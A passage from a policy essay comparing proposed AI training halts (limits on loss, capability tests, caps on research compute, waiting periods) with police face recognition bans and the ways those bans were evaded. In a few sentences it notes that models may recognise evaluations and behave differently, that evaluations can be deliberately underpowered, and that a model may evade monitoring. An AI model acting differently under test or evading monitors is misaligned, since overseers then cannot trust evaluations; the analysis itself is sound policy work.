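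Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Lowering a model's loss from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old rate of improvement and about eight months at the new one.

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This would create a series of moratoria, one at each limit, each with a condition for lifting it. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, when it should start, or who should judge whether a developer had met the milestone.

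Some experimental evidence supports using loss this way. Du and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, performed equally well on a range of tasks if their pretraining loss was the same. On some tasks the models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a particular value, and a regulator would want to know about such thresholds. But the experiment used the same data source, method of dividing text into tokens and network design throughout, while rival companies differ in all three.

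Differences in how models divide text into tokens can distort comparisons of their loss. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and the loss per token is lower. Suppose that one model divides a passage of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 0.80, and another divides it into 320 tokens, with an average loss of 0.625. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the second looks much closer to a limit of 0.60 per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes corrects for this, and *LLMs on the Line* (2025) uses this standard adjustment to compare models with different tokenizers. In response to the objection, OpenAI employees said that they had not made a specific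 proposal and that the adjustment was easy.

The published curve has its own weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that otherwise welcomes the publication. The test set was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. A shared test set kept secret by a third party would solve most of these problems.

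### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The most serious is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

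| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet follow the same pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one number. According to a set of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has added many tests of its own, so the scores are not directly comparable with the public index. Scores within the table can still be compared with each other.

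The omission could have mattered a great deal. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss, as Don't Worry About the Vase observed. If the signatories of the 2023 open letter had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" as having a slightly lower loss, OpenAI might have made nearly all its progress up to late 2025 without breaking the rule.

The second drawback of Kaplan's loss measure is that a developer can make a model's loss look worse while barely harming the model. For example, the developer could make the model reserve a tenth of its probability for nonsense. Every correct token would then get 90% of its former probability, which adds −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, to the loss. A loss of 0.70 would rise to 0.805, but the model would still rank sensible continuations in the same order and so remain nearly as useful. An inspector would spot this trick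 quickly, but a developer could choose subtler ones.

The third is that a rule limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, artificial tasks that models practise on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange.

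These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but Pachocki had not suggested doing so. The original proposal mentioned "other measurements" and said that loss misses advances outside pretraining. Both scientists want companies to publish loss figures and agree on limits, and they disagree mainly about how central loss should be. A low loss indicates that a model is at least fairly capable, so it could serve as one of several warning signs.

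### The AI Futures Project's critique

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple version of the idea, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this rule would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI.

A company could game a perplexity measure by training a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. Catching less obvious tricks would take skilled auditors who could read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. In some cases, it might be unclear whether the measure was being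 gamed. A company could have good technical reasons to switch to predicting several tokens at once, or to filling in gaps instead of predicting what comes next. The old measure would no longer fit the new model, and an auditor could not fairly call the change cheating.

Larsen and colleagues would limit research on pretraining methods as well as pretraining runs. Their larger worry is that researchers under a loss limit could keep discovering better training methods, building up an overhang. A company that broke the limit could then use all of these methods at once, and thieves could give them to someone outside the agreement.

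They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable systems despite the limit. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to be sufficient. They still support one if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because a first standard could be amended and extended. That argument is much stronger if companies treat the loss limit as a beginning than if they use it as a reason to refuse anything more.

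### Tested capabilities

The most direct approach is to forbid systems that can do certain things. Many developers already do something similar in their safety policies, naming in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. In one test for this capability, novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

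A limit on a model's abilities covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and it addresses the harm directly. Its main weakness is that evaluators can test a model only once it exists, so a developer may discover that it has exceeded the limit after the forbidden training has finished. Testing at intervals during the run would help, but abilities can appear between tests, and some emerge only after post-training. Predicting abilities from the training loss might help developers decide when to test more often.

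Tests miss abilities that nobody thought to test for. Developers can also get a low score by making little effort to bring out a model's abilities, for instance by denying it useful tools or enough time. Pachocki expects models to become increasingly aware of when someone is evaluating them, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Tests also become less useful as models approach the highest possible score. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating. A limit set at 95% on that test would never have stopped anyone. The capabilities that matter most for a halt are those relevant to AI research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues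 (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these are becoming harder to measure.

Combining many tests into an index helps because new tests can replace old ones. An index can also show progress that loss doesn't. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's loss was barely changing. On Anthropic's internal scale, a limit of 145 would have stopped o3 and allowed the other three models in the table above. But after half the tests had changed, someone would have to make sure that a score of 145 still represented the same level of capability.

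Kaplan proposes tracking loss and this kind of capability score, testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

### Caps on research compute

Other proposals would limit research rather than the resulting models. A cap on AI research compute restricts how much computing a company may spend on experiments and training in a given period, but lets it use its remaining chips to serve customers. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers this to any limit on models, because companies under a capability limit would keep accumulating better methods. The cap would work partly by lowering g, the rate at which methods improve in the formula above, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

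The company would have to report how it divides its chips between research and other work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on this division, the share of research that AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents.

A cap on research computing misses ideas that need little computing, and its main weakness is that research is hard to separate from other work. When a model writes code for an engineer at the company, the computing could count as research or as ordinary office work. A product team that tries two versions of a model on customers is both serving them and running an experiment. A company near its cap would have a strong incentive to classify doubtful cases as something other than research. It could also move chips back to research as soon as the cap ended, which Larsen and colleagues expect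 would produce a burst of progress.

The cap would still need revising. If a company is allowed to use 20,000 chips for research and methods improve sixfold in a year, those chips can then do work that would take 120,000 chips today.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a required delay before a developer may use a new model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic's 14-day trial is a voluntary example, and Amodei has asked for a legally required one. The delay is measured in days, which are easier to understand than a loss or an exponent. During that time, the company and outside evaluators can study the model before it helps build its successor.

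It is hard to define when a required waiting period begins and what it covers. Developers save versions of a model throughout training, and a company could use an unfinished version for research while the official run continued. It could also divide one large advance into several small ones, none of which counted as advancing the frontier. A rule could address both problems by covering saved versions and by measuring each model against the last one that had completed a waiting period. Even then, people could continue doing research with older models throughout the wait.

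The rule, like a cap on research compute, also has to separate AI research from other work. Measuring how much AI speeds up research is no easier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to do this for one company, with extensive access to internal information. Much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator enforcing a legal limit on acceleration would have to settle a question that well-informed people inside the company could not.

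### Bans on kinds of research

A ban on a kind of research has no numerical limit. Lawmakers might forbid work on more efficient pretraining, which would extend a suggestion by Larsen and colleagues. They might also forbid AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight, which Kaplan says companies must avoid. Inspectors would judge compliance by reading research plans, code and experiment records.

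This measure resembles a use ban more than the others do because it names a kind of conduct, and it does not go out of date when training becomes cheaper. But researchers can work on many ideas with small models and ordinary computers, and one project often serves several purposes. A method that makes a model cheaper to run for customers may also make the next one cheaper to train. A company could truthfully describe the work as cost-cutting, and the inspector would have to decide which purpose counted. Broad wording would also stop useful safety research, much as San Francisco's definition covered the staff's phones.

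### Disputed exceptions and moving thresholds

Courts have long dealt with the kind of vagueness found in Article 5(1)(h). A judge can decide whether ten minutes is a significant delay at a railway station, and the decision will still be useful years later. As searches of recordings become faster and cameras more common, the difference between live and later identification will protect people less, but scanning a crowd for a suspect will remain the same act however good the software is.

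Training limits bring similar disputes, over what counts as research or when a run has finished. Their effect also changes while the wording stays the same. A limit of 10^26 operations could become weaker every year, even if courts interpreted it perfectly, because developers could do more with each operation. A limit on loss stays equally strict as pretraining improves, but not as reinforcement learning improves, and a limit on a test score is meaningful only while strong models still get different scores.

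Someone therefore has to keep revising the limit, and their decisions largely determine how strict the halt is. The ban on live face recognition needs no comparable revision. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 when necessary to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. To choose a new figure well, the Commission would need to know how much compute current models took to train, which the companies know but outsiders have mostly had to guess.

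## Who must comply, and how completely

A ban on public face recognition usually binds many organisations, each responsible for a small share of the scanning, so it could still prevent most of the scanning if a few of them disobeyed. A halt on frontier training would at first bind a few companies, any one of which might be able to build the model the halt was meant to prevent, so a single violation might defeat it.

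### Police forces, shops and schools

A city's ban binds the city's own departments, and the police are usually the department most interested in the software. A nationwide US ban would have to reach thousands of forces. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (2022) counted 17,541 state and local law enforcement agencies in June 2018, with 1,214,000 full-time staff. About two-thirds were local police departments and 17% were sheriffs' offices. This is the latest such census, and it excludes federal agencies and the smallest part-time forces.

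A national ban on face recognition would need to cover far more agencies than seem to use the technology, because a small department without the software could ask a larger agency to run a search. *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023), from the Office of Pramila Jayapal, cited reports that hundreds of local, state and federal agencies had expanded their use of face recognition.

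Some of the largest users of face recognition are federal agencies. A May 2026 Congressional Research Service report describes three. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) photographs travellers at the border, the Transportation Security Administration checks faces at airports, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reportedly uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people it encounters. Some landlords also use face recognition to control entry to their buildings, including public housing.

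Most city bans on facial recognition don't cover private users. In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to restaurants, shops and other places open to the public, as The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reported. City staff had heard from residents about businesses' role in collecting and connecting people's information. The local business association asked for exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks, which suggests how many kinds of organisation a ban on private use can bind. The city did exempt anyone who needs the technology to comply with another law, such as US Customs and Border Protection at the airport.

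A ban can also cover private users in some sectors but not others. New York State bars public and private schools from buying or using face recognition, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The federal moratorium bill

The broadest current proposal in the United States is the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. Representative Pramila Jayapal, Senator Edward Markey and other Democrats reintroduced it on 25 September 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It is not law, and earlier versions did not pass.

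The bill described in IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) would stop federal agencies from using systems that identify people by face, voice, gait or other permanent physical traits. Only a later act of Congress could lift the prohibition. The bill would also make some federal grants to state and local governments conditional on their adopting similar moratoria. These provisions match those of the 2023 version, whose official text is more exact about who must comply.

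The U.S. Senate's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* (2023) would forbid any federal agency or official to "acquire, possess, access, or use" a biometric surveillance system in the United States, or to use information from a system that someone else operated. Its definition of an official includes contractors and subcontractors, so an agency could not avoid the ban by hiring a company to do the scanning. The ban would cover airports and border zones, and searches of recordings and photographs as well as live scans. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could continue testing the software, and fingerprints would be exempt.

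Under the 2023 text, a state, city or county without a substantially similar law or policy would lose access to the Byrne programme, a source of federal money for local law enforcement, from the next financial year. Local police could continue scanning if their government gave up that money. The text would not restrict shops or stadiums that scan customers for their own purposes, though a state or city could forbid this.

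Congress could lift the moratorium only by passing a law that named the permitted users and purposes, set minimum accuracy rates, and required audits that reported accuracy by gender, skin colour and age. The law would also have to protect due process, privacy and free speech. These conditions resemble those the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights recommended in 2021, but here it is clear who decides whether they have been met.

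Several of the same lawmakers had introduced a much narrower bill in February. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act would bar only ICE and CBP from acquiring or using biometric identification systems and make them delete the data they had collected, according to the Office of Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026). These two agencies are a tiny fraction of the total, but the sponsors of the September bill also single them out, because both use face recognition on the street as well as at the border. A ban that binds few parties can still prevent a lot of scanning.

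With both bills, as is common with bans on police technology, one branch of government makes the rule and another branch of the same government is the most likely to break it. The people who would normally investigate a breach may be committing it themselves, or may depend for evidence on those who are. The moratorium bill addresses this problem by letting affected individuals and state attorneys general sue the federal government.

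Under a training halt, by contrast, governments would start as regulators of private companies, but that might change. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that governments will play a major role in future AI projects and that the most serious attempts to evade an agreement will come from well-resourced states. In that case, a treaty would bind the governments that wrote it, and no higher authority could compel them to comply.

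### Developers, data centres and chips

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, so a halt set at the level of their best systems would affect them first. A somewhat lower limit would also bind two other American companies, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI), and several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, for a total of perhaps ten to fifteen companies. This count is rough because it depends on where the limit is set and on unreleased models that outsiders cannot see. Even so, the United States alone has more than a thousand times as many law enforcement agencies as there are frontier developers in the world.

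The main reason is money. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and about $0.9 billion a year to operate.

Developers often rent computers instead of owning them, so a halt might also have to bind the owners of data centres. These owners outnumber developers, and a halt could increase the number who must be covered. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to take place in a few large data centres as long as such runs are legal. If an agreement prohibited them, a cheating government might spread one run across many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Inspectors might then have to watch even fairly small data centres whose owners had never trained a frontier model and didn't intend to.

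Chip suppliers are a smaller group. Nvidia is the largest, and Broadcom supplies Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. A rule for suppliers could affect every developer at once, but only through future sales, so a developer that already had enough chips could carry on.

It is less clear how many governments must comply. Scher and Thiergart point out that one might be enough for a while. If the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights, it could control frontier development through domestic law. Otherwise, other governments would have to join, and the more widely the chips were spread, the more governments an agreement would need.

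So far, the commitments to slow down have bound only the companies that chose to make them. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to slow down, and OpenAI also paused training of its strongest models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with President Trump. Florida, by contrast, has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, which would be a binding halt on a single company.

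### How falling costs widen the circle

There are few frontier developers partly because of the race between them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending serves customers, but a company has to keep spending more to stay at the frontier, and most would-be rivals cannot. Under a halt, the forbidden level of capability would stay fixed while the cost of reaching it fell, so companies that could never have caught up during the race could reach it.

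Suppose that a forbidden training run needs all of a $38 billion data centre, and that better methods cut the hardware required by a factor of six each year, the estimate used earlier for algorithmic progress. The necessary data centre would cost about $6.3 billion after one year, about $1.1 billion after two, and about $180 million after three. Only a few companies and governments can spend $38 billion on one project, but many can spend $180 million. The cost would fall faster if chips also became cheaper, and more slowly if research into methods slowed.

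The same arithmetic applies to data centres that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At a sixfold yearly improvement, a site of that size could, after about 18 months, complete a run that would have needed all of Colossus 2 when the halt began. A halt that at first needed to cover only the largest sites would then have to cover this one too.

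The cost of running a finished model is falling even faster. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two. The rate varies greatly from case to case. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

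This 13-fold figure measures what a user pays for a model to answer the questions, not what the developer spent on building the model. These costs can change at different rates because developers can make a small, cheap model by training it on the answers of a large, expensive one. The figure therefore doesn't show that the number of companies able to train a frontier model is growing at the same rate.

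Lower running costs still help developers. Each practice attempt in reinforcement learning costs about as much as an ordinary use of the model, and developers also run models to write training data and do research. A company that could not afford to pretrain a frontier model might therefore be able to improve one that someone else has published.

Open models have a larger effect on rules about use. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that lag persists, anyone with a good gaming computer will soon have access to any frontier capability that developers allow to spread. A ban on one use of a language model could then have to bind far more people than a ban on police face recognition, and regulators would never notice most of the people bound by it.

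### What partial compliance is worth

If Portland enforces its ban and the next city has none, people in Portland's shops still avoid being scanned, though they lose that protection when they travel. Each additional city that adopts a ban protects people on its own streets, so the total benefit grows roughly in step with compliance. Similarly, if only half the states accepted federal grant conditions, residents of those states would still benefit.

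By contrast, a halt meant to keep a dangerous model from existing needs every capable developer to comply. If nine stop and the tenth builds the model, everyone is exposed to it, including people in countries where every developer obeyed. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least reliable party determines how well everyone is protected. If Florida stopped OpenAI, that would protect its residents from a dangerous model only if no other company built one.

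The same rate of compliance can produce very different results under a use ban and a development halt. Suppose ten parties are bound by a rule, and each independently has a 5% chance of breaching it. If the rule is a use ban and each party would otherwise cause a tenth of the harm, the ban prevents 95% of the harm on average. If the rule is a development halt that a single breach can defeat, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

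The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of parties.

| Parties bound | Average share of harm a use ban prevents | Chance of at least one breach of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 14% |
| 10 | 95% | 40% |
| 50 | 95% | 92% |

This is why a growing number of developers matters so much more to a halt. With ten developers, each would have to have a 0.5% chance of breaching the rule, about a tenth of what the illustration assumes, to keep the chance of any breach at 5%. With fifty developers, each one's chance would have to be 0.1%.

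The 95% figure overstates how much harm some use bans would prevent, because some parties do more of the harm than others and some are less likely to comply. Suppose one large agency does half of all the scanning and has a 50% chance of ignoring the ban, while nine smaller ones share the other half and each have a 5% chance. The ban would then prevent only about 73% of the harm on average. A single agency outside the ban can also undermine it by running searches for everyone else. The Markup examined bans in 17 places, and officials in six of them said that police could still get results from outside agencies or businesses.

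### Why an incomplete halt may still help

The 40% figure, on the other hand, may be too high for halts. Breaches are unlikely to be independent, since all the developers would face the same inspectors, political climate and temptations. If each still has a 5% chance of breaching the halt but they always act together, the chance of any breach is only 5%. At the opposite extreme, no more than one developer ever breaches the halt, perhaps because the prize is greatest for a developer whose rivals have all stopped. The chance of a breach is then 50%.

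A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a political crisis, and that each developer's chance of breaching the halt is 41% in a crisis and 1% otherwise. Each developer's overall chance of a breach is still 5%, but the chance of at least one breach is about 19%. When the halt fails, however, several developers are likely to abandon it together.

Some breaches would also fail. If a developer that broke the halt had only a one-in-five chance of finishing a dangerous model before somebody stopped it, the original 40% would fall to just under 10%.

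A halt that eventually fails can still delay dangerous AI, and the length of the delay depends more on which companies ignore the halt than on what percentage comply. Suppose the leading developer would have built a dangerous model in one year, and the only company to ignore the halt needs three. The halt then delays the model by two years, which could be valuable if researchers use them well. If the leader is the company that ignores the halt, there may be no delay at all.

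How much time an incomplete halt gains also depends on how dangerous models come about. If they appear more or less reliably once a developer reaches a certain level of capability, the date depends on the fastest remaining developer. If they result from accidents, such as a flawed training task that teaches a model to pursue the wrong aim, each additional developer adds to the risk. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance a year of such an accident, the chance of at least one in a year would be 65%, and the average wait for the first would be about a year and a half. If nine of them stopped, the chance would fall to 10% a year and the average wait would rise to ten years.

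On that assumption, a halt that one company ignored would still bring benefits roughly in proportion to compliance, much as a use ban would. But the calculation assumes that the holdout is no more likely to cause an accident than the others, and a company willing to ignore a halt adopted for safety reasons may well be less careful than the nine that obeyed it.

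## How breaches of use bans come to light

Breaches of a use ban seem easier to detect when the use is visible, as with a police camera van. But an ordinary street camera looks the same whether or not the software behind it can identify people, and nobody in the street can see a search that a detective runs, or asks someone else to run, from an office computer. In the American cities with the best-documented cases, such searches stayed hidden for a few months to several years, and were usually discovered through paperwork.

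### New Orleans

New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020 and partly reversed the ban in 2022, as Agaro recounts in *Project Dystopia* (2025). The 2022 ordinance let police use the technology to search for specific suspects in violent crimes, but not as a general "surveillance tool" for tracking people in public places. For each search, officers had to send a still image to a state office in Baton Rouge, where trained examiners ran the software and returned a match only if at least two of them agreed. The department then had to report its searches to the city council. Investigators complained that the process took too long, and the searches contributed to only one arrest between October 2022 and the spring of 2025.

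Some New Orleans officers had a faster method, which relied on alerts from Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. Project NOLA had access to about 5,000 cameras in the city, many of them on private businesses. In early 2023, Lagarde began adding cameras that could recognise faces, and the network eventually had more than 200 of them. When the software matched a passer-by to someone on Project NOLA's watchlist, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. This went on for about two years before The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) made it public in May 2025.

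The cameras were easy to see. One outside a French Quarter bar blinked red and blue and swivelled to follow people and cars. But NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* found that in December 2025, months after the story broke, most people on Bourbon Street still seemed unaware that many of the cameras above them could identify people by their faces.

City records were hardly more informative. Project NOLA had no formal contract with the city and charged it nothing, so the council had no purchase to question. The department's compulsory reports to the council included none of the cases. Officers also left face recognition out of their reports on most of the arrests for which the police released detailed records. In one 2024 case, a detective looking for a phone thief sent Lagarde still images of the suspect. The police report recorded that Lagarde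 had helped to identify the man, but omitted that software had recognised his face and that a live alert had later led officers to him. The Post's reporters pieced the case together partly from Project NOLA's Facebook page, where the group had described its success.

The reporters began requesting public records about the alerts in February 2025. In early April, a police captain identified the alerts as a potential problem during a review. On 8 April the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, emailed Project NOLA that the alerts must stop until she was sure they were lawful. Kirkpatrick has pointed out that she suspended the alerts before the story appeared. But journalists had been asking about them for roughly two months by then, so it is hard to know whether the department would have caught the problem unprompted.

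The Post concluded from police reports, court records and social media posts that the cameras had played a role in dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. Project NOLA's Facebook posts alone put the number at 34 or more, but nobody can check that figure because the city kept no count and the group publishes no full list. The true number could be higher, since Lagarde says he posts only a small fraction of the successful matches, or lower, since a police sergeant told the Post that Lagarde sometimes overstates how much the technology contributed. Without a full list, nobody can say how many people the software misidentified either.

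The suspension covered the app, but Project NOLA's staff kept receiving alerts and passing on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, later obtained thousands of pages of police records. Emails in those records show officers still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025, according to *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026). Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), presumes that the practice continues, but Wollenweber has received no records from after that month.

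Some officials deny that any of this broke the ordinance. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared a tip from Lagarde to a call from a resident who sees a crime from her window. The comparison is weaker when the police asked for help first, as they often did. So outsiders may need to know who contacted whom, as well as what the software did, before they can call something a breach.

### Asking another police force

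MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post article *Police in Austin, San Francisco secretly skirted facial recognition bans* that officers in both cities had got around the bans by asking other agencies for help.

The best record of the San Francisco searches is a letter that the San Francisco Police Department (2023) sent to the city's Board of Supervisors. In May 2020, ten months after the ban took effect, an officer twice sent photographs of suspects in robbery and assault cases to a fusion centre, an office where law enforcement agencies pool information. In June 2021, another officer sent images of a stabbing suspect to a fusion centre and, six days later, to the police in neighbouring Daly City. The letter lists these four requests, which the Post counts as at least five searches because one request covered two incidents.

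None of these searches produced a match. A San Francisco officer eventually recognised the stabbing suspect from an ordinary bulletin. Failed searches are especially hard to discover because they lead to no arrest, so no defence lawyer asks how the police found the suspect. The supervisors learned of these requests because the city's ordinance requires departments to report on surveillance technology. The letter reached them nearly 33 months after the first request and 20 months after the last. At least one outside group knew earlier. Secure Justice, which monitors police surveillance, received documents confirming the outsourced searches in 2021, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*.

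According to the letter, the department held its first training on the ordinance in September 2020, after the first officer's requests, so that officer may not have known the rule. The second officer had less reason not to know it. That request came about five months after a bulletin told all members of the department that using information from face recognition was unlawful, with very narrow exceptions.

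Another San Francisco case came to light in September 2020, when a face recognition match turned up in the prosecution of a man accused of firing a gun. The police had circulated his photograph in a bulletin, and the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion centre outside the city's control, had replied with a name found by its face recognition software. The police said that several officers had already recognised him. The centre's director told The Markup that it runs a face search whenever it receives an identification request. A bulletin can therefore set off a search without mentioning face recognition. The ordinance tolerates matches that nobody asked for, so whether there was a breach may depend on how an officer worded the request.

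How often this happened is disputed. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, told the Post there was evidence that the police commonly used such bulletins as a workaround. A police spokesman called that an "outlandish conspiracy theory". KALW (2024) reported that Secure Justice sued the city in July 2024, citing officers' emails and alleging that the department had left several breaches out of its annual reports.

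Austin's ban, passed in June 2020, also covers information obtained from face recognition. Austin officers turned to police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, who had access to Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of images collected from the web. The Washington Post found at least 13 cases between May 2022 and January 2024. Austin officers explicitly asked for a face search in at least six, and Leander police sent results without clearly having been asked in at least seven more. One detective wrote that his robbery unit had referred him to the Leander officer who ran most of the searches, so others in the department knew about the arrangement.

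Some of the Austin searches produced suspects, at least two of whom were awaiting trial when the story appeared in May 2024. The emails came from public records requests and confidential sources. The workaround may have made the breach easier to prove, because each request left messages in two police departments, and a journalist could ask either one for them. If Austin had owned the software, the only trace might have been an entry in its own search log.

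### Milwaukee

Milwaukee's police were under no moratorium on face recognition until February 2026, so their earlier searches did not breach one. Those searches are still good evidence of how long police can use the technology without the public noticing.

The ACLU of Wisconsin first became suspicious in 2024, when someone spotted a mention of face recognition in a state appeals court case. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Milwaukee police admitted in April 2025 that they had been sending requests to other agencies for two to three years. The department was seeking its own face recognition contract at the time. Police later said that the practice began before their chief took over in 2021, according to WPR's *Police in Wisconsin want to use facial recognition technology but face pushback*. In November 2025 the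 ACLU learned of 18 investigations in which Milwaukee police had used neighbouring agencies' software.

The civilian commission that oversees Milwaukee's police did not realise that the department was still running facial recognition searches until 5 February 2026, when Commissioner Krissie Fung asked at a meeting and a police inspector confirmed it. The department still had no written procedure for the searches and did not track when it made them, according to WUWM's *Milwaukee commission finds out MPD is using facial recognition tech without operating*. The next day the police chief announced a moratorium. The questioning and public anger led to the moratorium, which the commission could not have ordered itself because a state law had already taken away its power over police policy.

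Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reported in September 2026 that Milwaukee County prosecutors were still pursuing cases in which investigators had used face recognition before the moratorium. Prosecutors said that they treat a match only as a lead and give the defence any information they receive about it. In one 2021 case, they disclosed all five possible suspects that a search had returned. But prosecutors may not receive everything. The ACLU read police reports from more than a dozen cases that the police department had identified as involving face recognition, and many of the reports did not mention it. Public defenders have learned to look for vague phrases such as "investigative lead".

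These old cases also make the moratorium harder to check. If face recognition turns up in a Milwaukee prosecution next year, that alone will not prove a breach, because the search may have taken place before February 2026. Somebody would have to find out when the search took place, and the department was not keeping track.

### How long each channel took

The table shows how each practice became known and how long that took.

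| Practice | What brought it to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Live alerts in New Orleans | Journalists, using public records requests | A little over two years from the first alerts |
| San Francisco's requests to other agencies | A police report to the Board of Supervisors | Nearly 33 months for the first request, 20 for the last |
| San Francisco gun case | A criminal prosecution | At most 14 months, since the ban was only that old |
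| Austin's searches through Leander | Journalists, using records requests and confidential sources | Two years for the first known search, four months for the last |
| Milwaukee's searches through other agencies | A court case, then a police admission | More than three years from first use to the admission |
| Milwaukee's continued searches | A question at an oversight meeting | Ten months after the admission |

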